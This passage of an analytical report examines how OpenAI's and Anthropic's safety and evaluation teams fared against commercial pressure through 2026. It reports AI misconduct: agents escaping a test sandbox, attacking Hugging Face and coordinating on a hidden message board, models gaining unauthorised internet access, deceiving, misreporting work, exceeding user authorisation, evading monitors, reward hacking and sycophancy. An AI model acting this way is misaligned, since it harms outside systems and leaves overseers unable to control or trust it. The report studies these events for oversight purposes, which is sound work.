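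The effects also vary widely in size. The Patent Office's bias was several percentage points, while Gujarat's auditors missed most violations. One likely reason is that each factory chose its own auditor and could switch the next year, whereas an American inventor can't take an application to a rival patent office. Patent examiners also have to follow published legal standards, and courts can overturn their mistakes.

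A tight budget seems to make the problem worse, but the evidence for this is thinner and comes mainly from the Patent Office, where the result of one of the two tests weakened under closer examination. Gujarat's low audit prices fit the same pattern, though the experiment didn't vary the price separately. The credit-rating studies provide little evidence about scarcity either way, and the large rating agencies of recent decades have not been short of money.

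An AI developer's evaluation team is most like the patent examiners. Its members are salaried and earn nothing extra from either verdict, but their employer earns money from a model only once it goes on sale. The patent studies suggest that an employer's financial interest can be enough to affect salaried experts' decisions, even without a bonus for approvals. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model applies only if someone in the organisation receives such a bonus, and the examiners' overtime may have been a weak version of one.

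It is less clear whether a rich developer would behave like the Patent Office in its good years. If it did, Anthropic's cash reserves would protect its evaluators better than any policy. But the patent examiners' bias shrank in good years because their managers apparently wanted only enough money to do the job. A company whose shareholders expect rapid growth never reaches a point where it has earned enough, so large cash reserves might change very little. The FDA's experience suggests monitoring launch deadlines as well as finances, because a developer that has promised to launch by a certain date can put its evaluators under pressure however much money it has.

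## What happened to the safety and evaluation teams at OpenAI?

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI, and in July 2026 it divided the work of a fourth. No other AI developer has such a long public record of these changes. Much of the record comes from unnamed employees or people who had just left unhappy, so it is more reliable about what happened to each team than about why.

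### Superalignment and the promised 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would have four years to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a safety researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The promise seemed to reserve computing power for the team, but its wording was ambiguous. OpenAI might have meant a fifth of its chips at any time, or a fixed amount of computing to be used over four years, which would be only 5% a year if the team used it evenly. Either way, the promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so OpenAI could have kept it while the team's share shrank. If OpenAI's computing power then doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after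 three.

The team apparently didn't get even that much. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that it never came close to 20%. OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how much the team received. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, also quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied publicly that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do.

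Sutskever left the same month, and OpenAI closed the team, saying it would integrate the researchers more deeply into its other research. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the work on alignment (getting models to act as people intend) but left for Anthropic that August.

Altman restated the pledge that summer as at least 20% of computing power for safety efforts across the whole company. The original promise was for research that no current product needed. The new version is much easier to keep because "safety efforts" can include work OpenAI has to do anyway before it can sell a chatbot to businesses, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

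The safety team's refused requests for chips are probably the best evidence from OpenAI that such a team can lose out to other work. But OpenAI had little revenue at the time compared with what it was raising from investors, so any commercial pressure came mostly from expected sales. The refusals may also have had a cause unrelated to money. The team's leader, Sutskever, had voted with other directors in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. That might well have made it harder for the team to get chips.

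In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the terms, but we can't assume that people who left quietly before then were content.

### Two teams that gave advice

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Miles Brundage, the team's senior adviser, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, and the company moved his colleagues to various other departments. Obsolete reports that he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish, though he thought some limits were reasonable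 for a company.

OpenAI said it supported the team leader's decision to do policy research outside the industry. It is hard to tell whether the company closed the team because he was leaving or would have closed it anyway.

Some of the team's projects went to Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people that OpenAI had created a month earlier under Joshua Achiam. It helped staff and the public understand the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed this team too and moved its members elsewhere. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. OpenAI made Achiam chief futurist, but he had left by August.

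Neither team tested models for danger, so closing them did not directly weaken any test. But their work is easy to lose in a reorganisation, because asking whether the company is ready for what it is building has no due date. Somebody would probably notice if nobody took over a cybersecurity test, because the next report would be due.

### The economists' complaints

OpenAI's economic researchers, whose work included studying how AI affects jobs, moved in 2024 from AGI Readiness to a group under the company's first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about economic harm and preferred favourable ones. At least two economic researchers had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between careful analysis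 and acting as the company's advocate.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a note to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it also puts AI into the world and so has to build solutions as well as publish research on problems. A spokesperson added that OpenAI had widened its economic research since hiring Chatterji.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a team can gain staff and topics while its more pessimistic papers go unpublished. Outsiders can count only the published papers. It would help to know which studies the researchers proposed and finished, and which OpenAI refused to release. A promise, made before anyone has seen the results, to publish certain studies would answer the criticism better than a larger team would.

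If OpenAI did hold back such findings, it may have done so for political reasons, and lost sales probably weren't the main worry. A study predicting job losses might persuade some employers to buy the product, but it would be more awkward in front of legislators, who can regulate the company.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and one of Cunningham's co-authors on a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, resigned in February 2026 on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in the chatbot. She explained in The New York Times that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and argued that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She did not consider all advertising wrong, and she expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, but she thought the income would give the company strong reasons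 to break those rules later.

OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements, keep them from influencing answers and keep users' conversations private from advertisers. It also argued that advertising would pay for free access for people who can't afford a subscription. Hitzig suggested other ways to fund it, such as a surcharge on companies that use AI to replace labour.

Her resignation has the clearest connection to revenue of any departure from OpenAI. But she was predicting how a company with advertisers would behave, and she did not report that OpenAI had already broken its rules. She also wrote little in her essay about whether safety or evaluation staff had lost chips, access or authority.

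### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested the company's models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI created the team in October 2023, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). It covered persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and models that could copy or adapt themselves without human help. In December 2023, OpenAI published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

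The Preparedness team rarely kept a leader for long. Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, ran it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to write code again as an "intern" on a healthcare team. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team.

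Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July, and the company put safety and research under one vice-president (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson said in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides accept that OpenAI divides the work by subject, and they disagree mainly about whether specialists who report to the same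 person still count as a team.

The answer matters most for risks that span more than one subject. Suppose a model is fairly good at breaking into computers and at improving its own code. The specialist in each subject might not be alarmed, although the combination could be dangerous, so someone has to put the results together. Jain may do that herself, but OpenAI didn't say so in its statement.

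Some news outlets also assumed that Preparedness still had powers it had probably lost much earlier. The Next Web wrote that the old team decided whether a model had reached a critical level of risk. But in April 2025 a spokesperson had told Obsolete that preparedness work was already spread across several teams. A staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal, was deciding which safeguards a model needed. The July 2026 reorganisation therefore probably took less authority from Preparedness than the headlines suggested. Axios reports that Agarwal left the same month, and her departure may have mattered as much as the reorganisation.

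OpenAI also changed the team's written remit in April 2025, when a new version of the framework removed persuasion from the risks that the company tracks for catastrophic harm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was happy overall to see an update but objected that OpenAI had quietly dropped a promise to test models it had specially trained to be good at dangerous tasks. These changes came more than a year before anyone reported that the team was gone.

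### The case for spreading the work out

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The company had given much the same reason when it closed its Superalignment team. The argument has some merit, even though it could be a standard excuse.

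People can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, but a biologist who works beside the people choosing the training data can object before they use it. The Next Web notes that many security departments have moved toward placing specialists within teams this way and consider it an improvement.

The old arrangement also had an imperfect record. The Preparedness team still existed when the agents attacked Hugging Face, so a separate team doesn't guarantee that such failures will be prevented, although we can't tell whether a dispersed one would have done better. In August, after the reorganisation, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking abilities, so someone there still had enough influence to make that happen.

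Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that it is risky for evaluators to work beside engineers if the engineers' manager also sets the evaluators' pay. OpenAI says its risk leaders report to Jain instead, which is reassuring on this point. But one vice-president now oversees both research and safety, and the same conflict could arise at that level if that person has to deliver a new model by a certain date.

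OpenAI also called the reorganisation "streamlining", a reason that is harder to reconcile with deeper integration. Altman had told employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and according to Infobae, the Financial Times linked the end of Preparedness to that effort. But OpenAI also shut down Sora, its commercial video app, so it may have cut safety teams to focus its attention rather than out of hostility to safety.

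### Dismissals, a resignation and a return

The record since the reorganisation is mixed. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major products, left around the end of September 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing products and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures.

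Robinson criticised a method that a laboratory without customers could also use. But early release brings in money sooner, so a company that depends on sales has an extra reason to prefer it.

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Its security staff had suspected them of leaking details of secret model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The staff examined the researchers' personal phones and found that some had set their messages to disappear.

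In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a press leak and say they followed the working norms of the time. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation and that close contact with outsiders was part of the job. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that managers gave him nothing in writing. He believes the company fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

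OpenAI says it found violations of "clear policies" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter describes. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders say the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns.

Nobody outside OpenAI can judge the breach, since the company has not described it. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company was still making them up. That disagreement should be easy to check against the text of the rules as they stood over the summer.

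There is some evidence against a general ban on dissent. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, and that the company had until then encouraged open disagreement. Their fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR also hasn't come true. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could still make other researchers more cautious, because colleagues don't know what the three did wrong.

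Commercial secrecy is part of this dispute. Model designs are valuable to competitors, and Anthropic also tells its staff not to share them with METR. But a developer funded entirely by investors would guard its designs just as closely, so the secrecy doesn't depend on revenue.

Madry, the first head of Preparedness, returned to OpenAI in October after leaving in May to work on making AI more useful to businesses. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he now thinks safety has to become a central priority. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had asked him to come back and work on the pace of AI progress and how it should affect OpenAI's strategy. This may give a safety specialist more influence than he had before, but it does not rebuild Preparedness, because neither man announced a team or any authority to stop a launch.

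### What each team lost

The five parts of a mandate did not change together, and for several of them there is no public evidence at all.

| Team | Written remit | Resources | Access to models and data | Authority over releases | Freedom to publish or dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ended as a separate team; research continued elsewhere | Reportedly far below the promised 20% | Unknown | No known power to block a launch | Published research; exit terms discouraged criticism until May 2024 |
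| AGI Readiness | Passed to several other groups | Unknown | Unknown | Advice only | Brundage cited limits on publishing |
| Mission Alignment | Ended as a separate team | Its six or seven members moved elsewhere | Unknown | None known | No known complaint |
| Preparedness | Narrower after April 2025, then split by subject | No reported job losses | Possibly better beside the engineers | Mostly with a staff committee by April 2025 | No known complaint from the team itself |
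| Economic research | Broader, according to OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Staff said OpenAI held back unwelcome findings |

The Superalignment team most clearly lost resources, and the economists complained mainly about limits on their freedom to publish. Authority would matter most for the Preparedness team, but the public evidence about it is poor.

The list also covers only teams that OpenAI closed, divided or quarrelled with. It leaves out safety researchers who stayed. OpenAI doesn't publish how many safety researchers it employs, so the total could have risen throughout this period.

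### Team changes beside revenue and listing plans

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualized revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) gives $24 billion for the end of 2025 and about $40 billion for August 2026. In some of those years, investors' expectations rose even faster than its sales.

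| Date | Teams and staff | Revenue and investors |
|---|---|---|
| July to October 2023 | Superalignment and Preparedness begin | Run rate of about $2 billion for the year |
| May 2024 | Superalignment closes; Sutskever and Leike leave | Run rate on its way to $6 billion |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness closes; Brundage leaves | New funding values OpenAI at $157 billion |
| April 2025 | News emerges that Candela has left Preparedness | New funding values OpenAI at $300 billion |
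| December 2025 | Wired reports the economists' complaints | Run rate of about $24 billion |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment closes; Hitzig resigns; Scandinaro joins | ChatGPT starts to carry advertisements |
| July 2026 | Heidecke and Agarwal leave; OpenAI divides up Preparedness | Run rate near $40 billion; the company prepares to list |
| September to October 2026 | Robinson resigns; OpenAI dismisses three researchers; Madry returns | Listing now expected in 2027 at the earliest |

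The order of these events does not show that revenue or the planned listing caused any of them. OpenAI raised money or reported record sales so often that almost any change to a team would have happened around the same time. It also reorganised nearly all of its other teams, and Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists the heads of marketing and robotics among those who left in 2026.

Comparing the safety teams with OpenAI's commercial teams would be more informative than a timeline. If OpenAI closed or merged half of its product groups over these three years, what happened to the safety teams would not be unusual, but it would need explaining if most product groups survived. Nobody outside the company can make this comparison properly, because the public accounts cover famous departures and leave out most of the ordinary teams.

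The record counts against two of the simpler theories. Teams closed abruptly under the same chief executive, which fits poorly with gradual mission drift. The separate teams also didn't become more secure as sales rose twentyfold, as they should have if growing revenue reliably protected work that brings in no revenue, although their work may have survived inside other groups.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, claiming that the Hugging Face attack resulted from a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Bonta's claim is still only an allegation, but if the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to hand over internal messages about who asked for chips, staff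 or a delay, and why managers refused.

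## When tests stood in the way of a release, which gave way?

Evaluators have real authority only if a bad test result can delay something that would earn money. OpenAI and Anthropic have described several decisions that tested this, and journalists have reported others. In the best-known decisions of 2025, the companies went ahead with the release. In 2026 both companies stopped training or held models back several times, often after their models had broken into other people's computers.

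### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the launch. OpenAI ran automated tests on the update, tried it on a small number of users, and asked experienced staff to talk to it. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the update, but some of the experienced staff said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of their pre-launch tests measured it.

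OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numerical results and a vague worry, and it went with the results. The company doesn't say who made the decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it now thinks this helped make the model too agreeable. A model that has learned to please people will also do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased, so the users' approval could hardly have revealed the fault.

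Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to give its measurements more weight than its testers' judgment. That mistake resembles the neglect of unmeasured work in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, but their model is about pay, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention money. A charity with a popular free chatbot could have made the same mistake. A vague feeling is also a weak reason to stop a launch, because a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little.

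On the other hand, this was a routine update. OpenAI had made five major updates to the same model in less than a year, so it would have lost very little by waiting another fortnight, yet it overruled its testers.

According to OpenAI's account, the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, such as people asking for help with an attack. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but used those tests more to track its progress than to stop a release. After the withdrawal, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when users liked the model.

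### Months of testing, then days

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testers' time from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one of them called this reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

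OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster, and a spokesperson later pointed to the new version of its safety framework. The reply is reasonable for some kinds of test, since a computer can put ten thousand questions to a model overnight and mark the answers. It is less convincing for tests in which experts try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, because they need time to learn how the model behaves. Six months may also be too high a standard, since much less was known about what GPT-4 might do than about most later models.

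The report didn't identify a danger that the shorter tests missed or a warning that managers ignored. It is evidence that the testers lost time, and only indirect evidence that they lost authority. However, a developer that cuts the testing period has less need to overrule its testers, because they have less time to find problems to object to.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

A safety framework is supposed to settle these conflicts before anyone has a launch date to defend. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its framework that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, disclose the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of safeguards may depend on whether other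 developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic's policy at the time also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed the same danger threshold without those safeguards.

There is a serious argument for these clauses. If anyone can already use a rival's model to plan a cyberattack, a developer prevents few attacks by withholding a similar model, because attackers will use the rival's. It also loses customers to the less careful company.

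One careless developer can free all the others from their promises. If three companies have the same clause and a fourth releases a model without safeguards, each of the three may relax its own, and each can then cite the other two. The company that decides whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" also profits if they aren't. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used its clause so far.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge, in place since 2023, to pause development if the company couldn't make its safeguards adequate. Goldman (2026) writes in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that Anthropic would no longer hold back on its own from developing a model simply because it didn't yet know how to make it safe. Under the new policy, its decision to pause depends partly on whether it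 has a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's reason was that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Critics can point out that Anthropic made the change while its sales were growing fast. Its run rate had passed $19 billion by early March, nearly triple the figure at the end of 2025, Goldman reports. But a developer funded by donations could make the same argument about competitors. Anthropic also didn't give in to every customer that winter. Within days of the change, it fell out with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

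Whatever Anthropic's motive, the new policy weakens its evaluators' position on paper. Under the old policy, they could have demanded a halt by showing that the safeguards weren't good enough. Now they would also have to argue that Anthropic is far enough ahead of its competitors to halt, and commercial staff will usually know more about the market than they do.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

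In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its AI agents could break into software. Some of the agents escaped from the sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The agents had left each other notes for months on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know existed.

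Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. The company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

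A test result then gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down. On 6 August its staff concluded from tests of Astra, an unreleased model, that they couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of skill at hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that the company was pausing any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the safety framework required OpenAI to slow down. The Preparedness team's rules still worked, despite what had happened to the team the week before, and evaluators' findings delayed a valuable product.

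Forlini reports that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to accept in full, because OpenAI named the attack in its own announcement as one of two events behind the slowdown, and the earliest restrictions came immediately after it. But the Astra results would have called for tighter security even if no agent had escaped.

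eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that this was far from a general freeze, since product work, most research and most deployment carried on. OpenAI says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no total. Outside experts estimated that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. At a run rate of $40 billion, OpenAI takes in about $4.6 million an hour, so the investigation used up between one and a little over three hours of revenue.

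The monitoring that OpenAI introduced afterwards is a heavier burden. Automated detectors watch models while they work, and more powerful systems investigate anything suspicious. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Unlike the two-week pause, this cost continues for as long as the monitoring does.

A similar but smaller incident followed on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October with no internet access for models in training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI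 training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether or not a company does so by choice. Both pauses fit that description fairly well. But OpenAI set the standard and decided when it had met it, and it lost money every day of each pause.

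### Astra goes on sale

OpenAI decided on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. It began to release Astra two days later, four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company thought its safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release it.

The company at first offered Astra's advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems. In tests with users trying to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

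The restrictions affected ordinary customers too. OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users might only have to approve an action, but tasks sent through the API, which businesses build into their own software, would stop. Businesses pay a good deal for agents that can work unattended for hours. OpenAI admitted that the restrictions would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, so in this case a safety concern made the product worse to use on the day it went on sale.

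The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* objected that OpenAI was selling a model that sometimes tried to evade oversight. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that OpenAI would probably fail to notice if the model secretly underperformed in tests, and that one of the company's monitoring researchers was publicly worried about this.

OpenAI answered that Astra was safer than the model it replaced. In OpenAI's overview of its safety tests, Astra handled high-risk requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The company also built a test scenario, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

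These results are encouraging, but less so if Astra can tell when it is being tested. The previous model also fell into the trap more than half the time, so doing better than it is a low bar. If evaluators can say only that a model is better than the last one, they have a weak case for stopping any launch, because most new models will pass.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, describes the test results that led to this. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them first. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that on both points it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray 2026, *OpenAI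 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI hasn't said publicly who made the final decision.

OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, and the announcement came just before its annual developer conference. Its evaluators did not give way before this deadline, though we might have expected them to, since the FDA's reviewers bunched their approvals before deadlines.

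The decision also marks a change since GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track its progress. Seventeen months later, it withheld a finished model because of such results. Its sales had grown several times over in the meantime, so this case doesn't fit a simple theory that evaluators lose authority as revenue grows.

OpenAI's decision to hold back the model deserves only limited weight. The company announced it eight days after the September escape, while its training was still on hold and the press was watching. Launching a model known for exceeding its authority would have been awkward that week, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

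It is also unclear how far OpenAI fixed the fault. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version and a few days before Anthropic's stock market listing. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work and was better at evading monitors in some tests. Misleading reports were one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Outsiders would need to see how GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 scored on the same tests to know whether OpenAI repaired the model or lowered its standard for release.

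The day after that launch, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company's safety requirements were slowing its releases and cited GPT-6.1 as an example. Models now need a safety review before they move from research to use by staff, and another before they reach customers. It adds that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them. This wording leaves open which decisions either group will see.

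### Anthropic's slowdown began before the break-ins

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times, because an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests.

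Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped using the riskier training environments for several weeks, which slowed the development of new models. Pausing tests does not reduce sales unless a release has to wait for the results, but the company knows less about its models while the pause lasts.

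The same post revealed that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move started in April (Fortune, 2026), so it was not a response to the July incidents, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentioned it alongside the pauses.

Anthropic says that its security team concluded in early April that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers moved from training models to the security effort, and every team had to meet strict conditions before it could return to its usual work. Most had done so by early summer. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic also decided in April not to release its Mythos model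 to the public because of its hacking abilities.

Anthropic had shown smaller signs of restraint even earlier. In February it threw away three days of training on an early version of Mythos after the model started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and earning rewards for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing new ones faster than anyone could check them. During the pause it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and removed those environments until they were fixed.

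By Anthropic's account, a team that brings in no revenue interrupted the work of teams that do, months before any public embarrassment. OpenAI's record has no example as clear. No outsider has confirmed Anthropic's account, and the company had good reason in late August to show that it had acted early.

It was also a relatively easy case, because the work helped the business too. Security staff protect the company's most valuable asset, Claude, from theft. Faulty training environments produce worse coding assistants as well as less trustworthy ones. Managers have much less reason to resist such work than, say, a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

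The disruption didn't visibly hurt sales. Anthropic's revenue run rate nearly quadrupled from $19 billion in early March to $71 billion at the end of September, although it might have grown faster with the features that the product teams didn't build.

Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release hadn't revealed the risk of misbehaviour as serious as the break-ins. Evaluators wouldn't have blocked the launch even with full power to do so, because they didn't know of a reason to.

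### Did a warning come first, or an incident?

If developers slow down only after a public failure, their evaluators have less influence than the list of pauses suggests.

| Decision | What came before it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves engineers to security, April 2026 | A warning from its security team | Until early summer for most teams |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack, then test results on Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
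| Anthropic pauses risky training, August 2026 | Break-ins by Claude models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's hacking functions, September 2026 | Test results, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack | No fixed end |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September 2026 | A research model's escape | 11 days |
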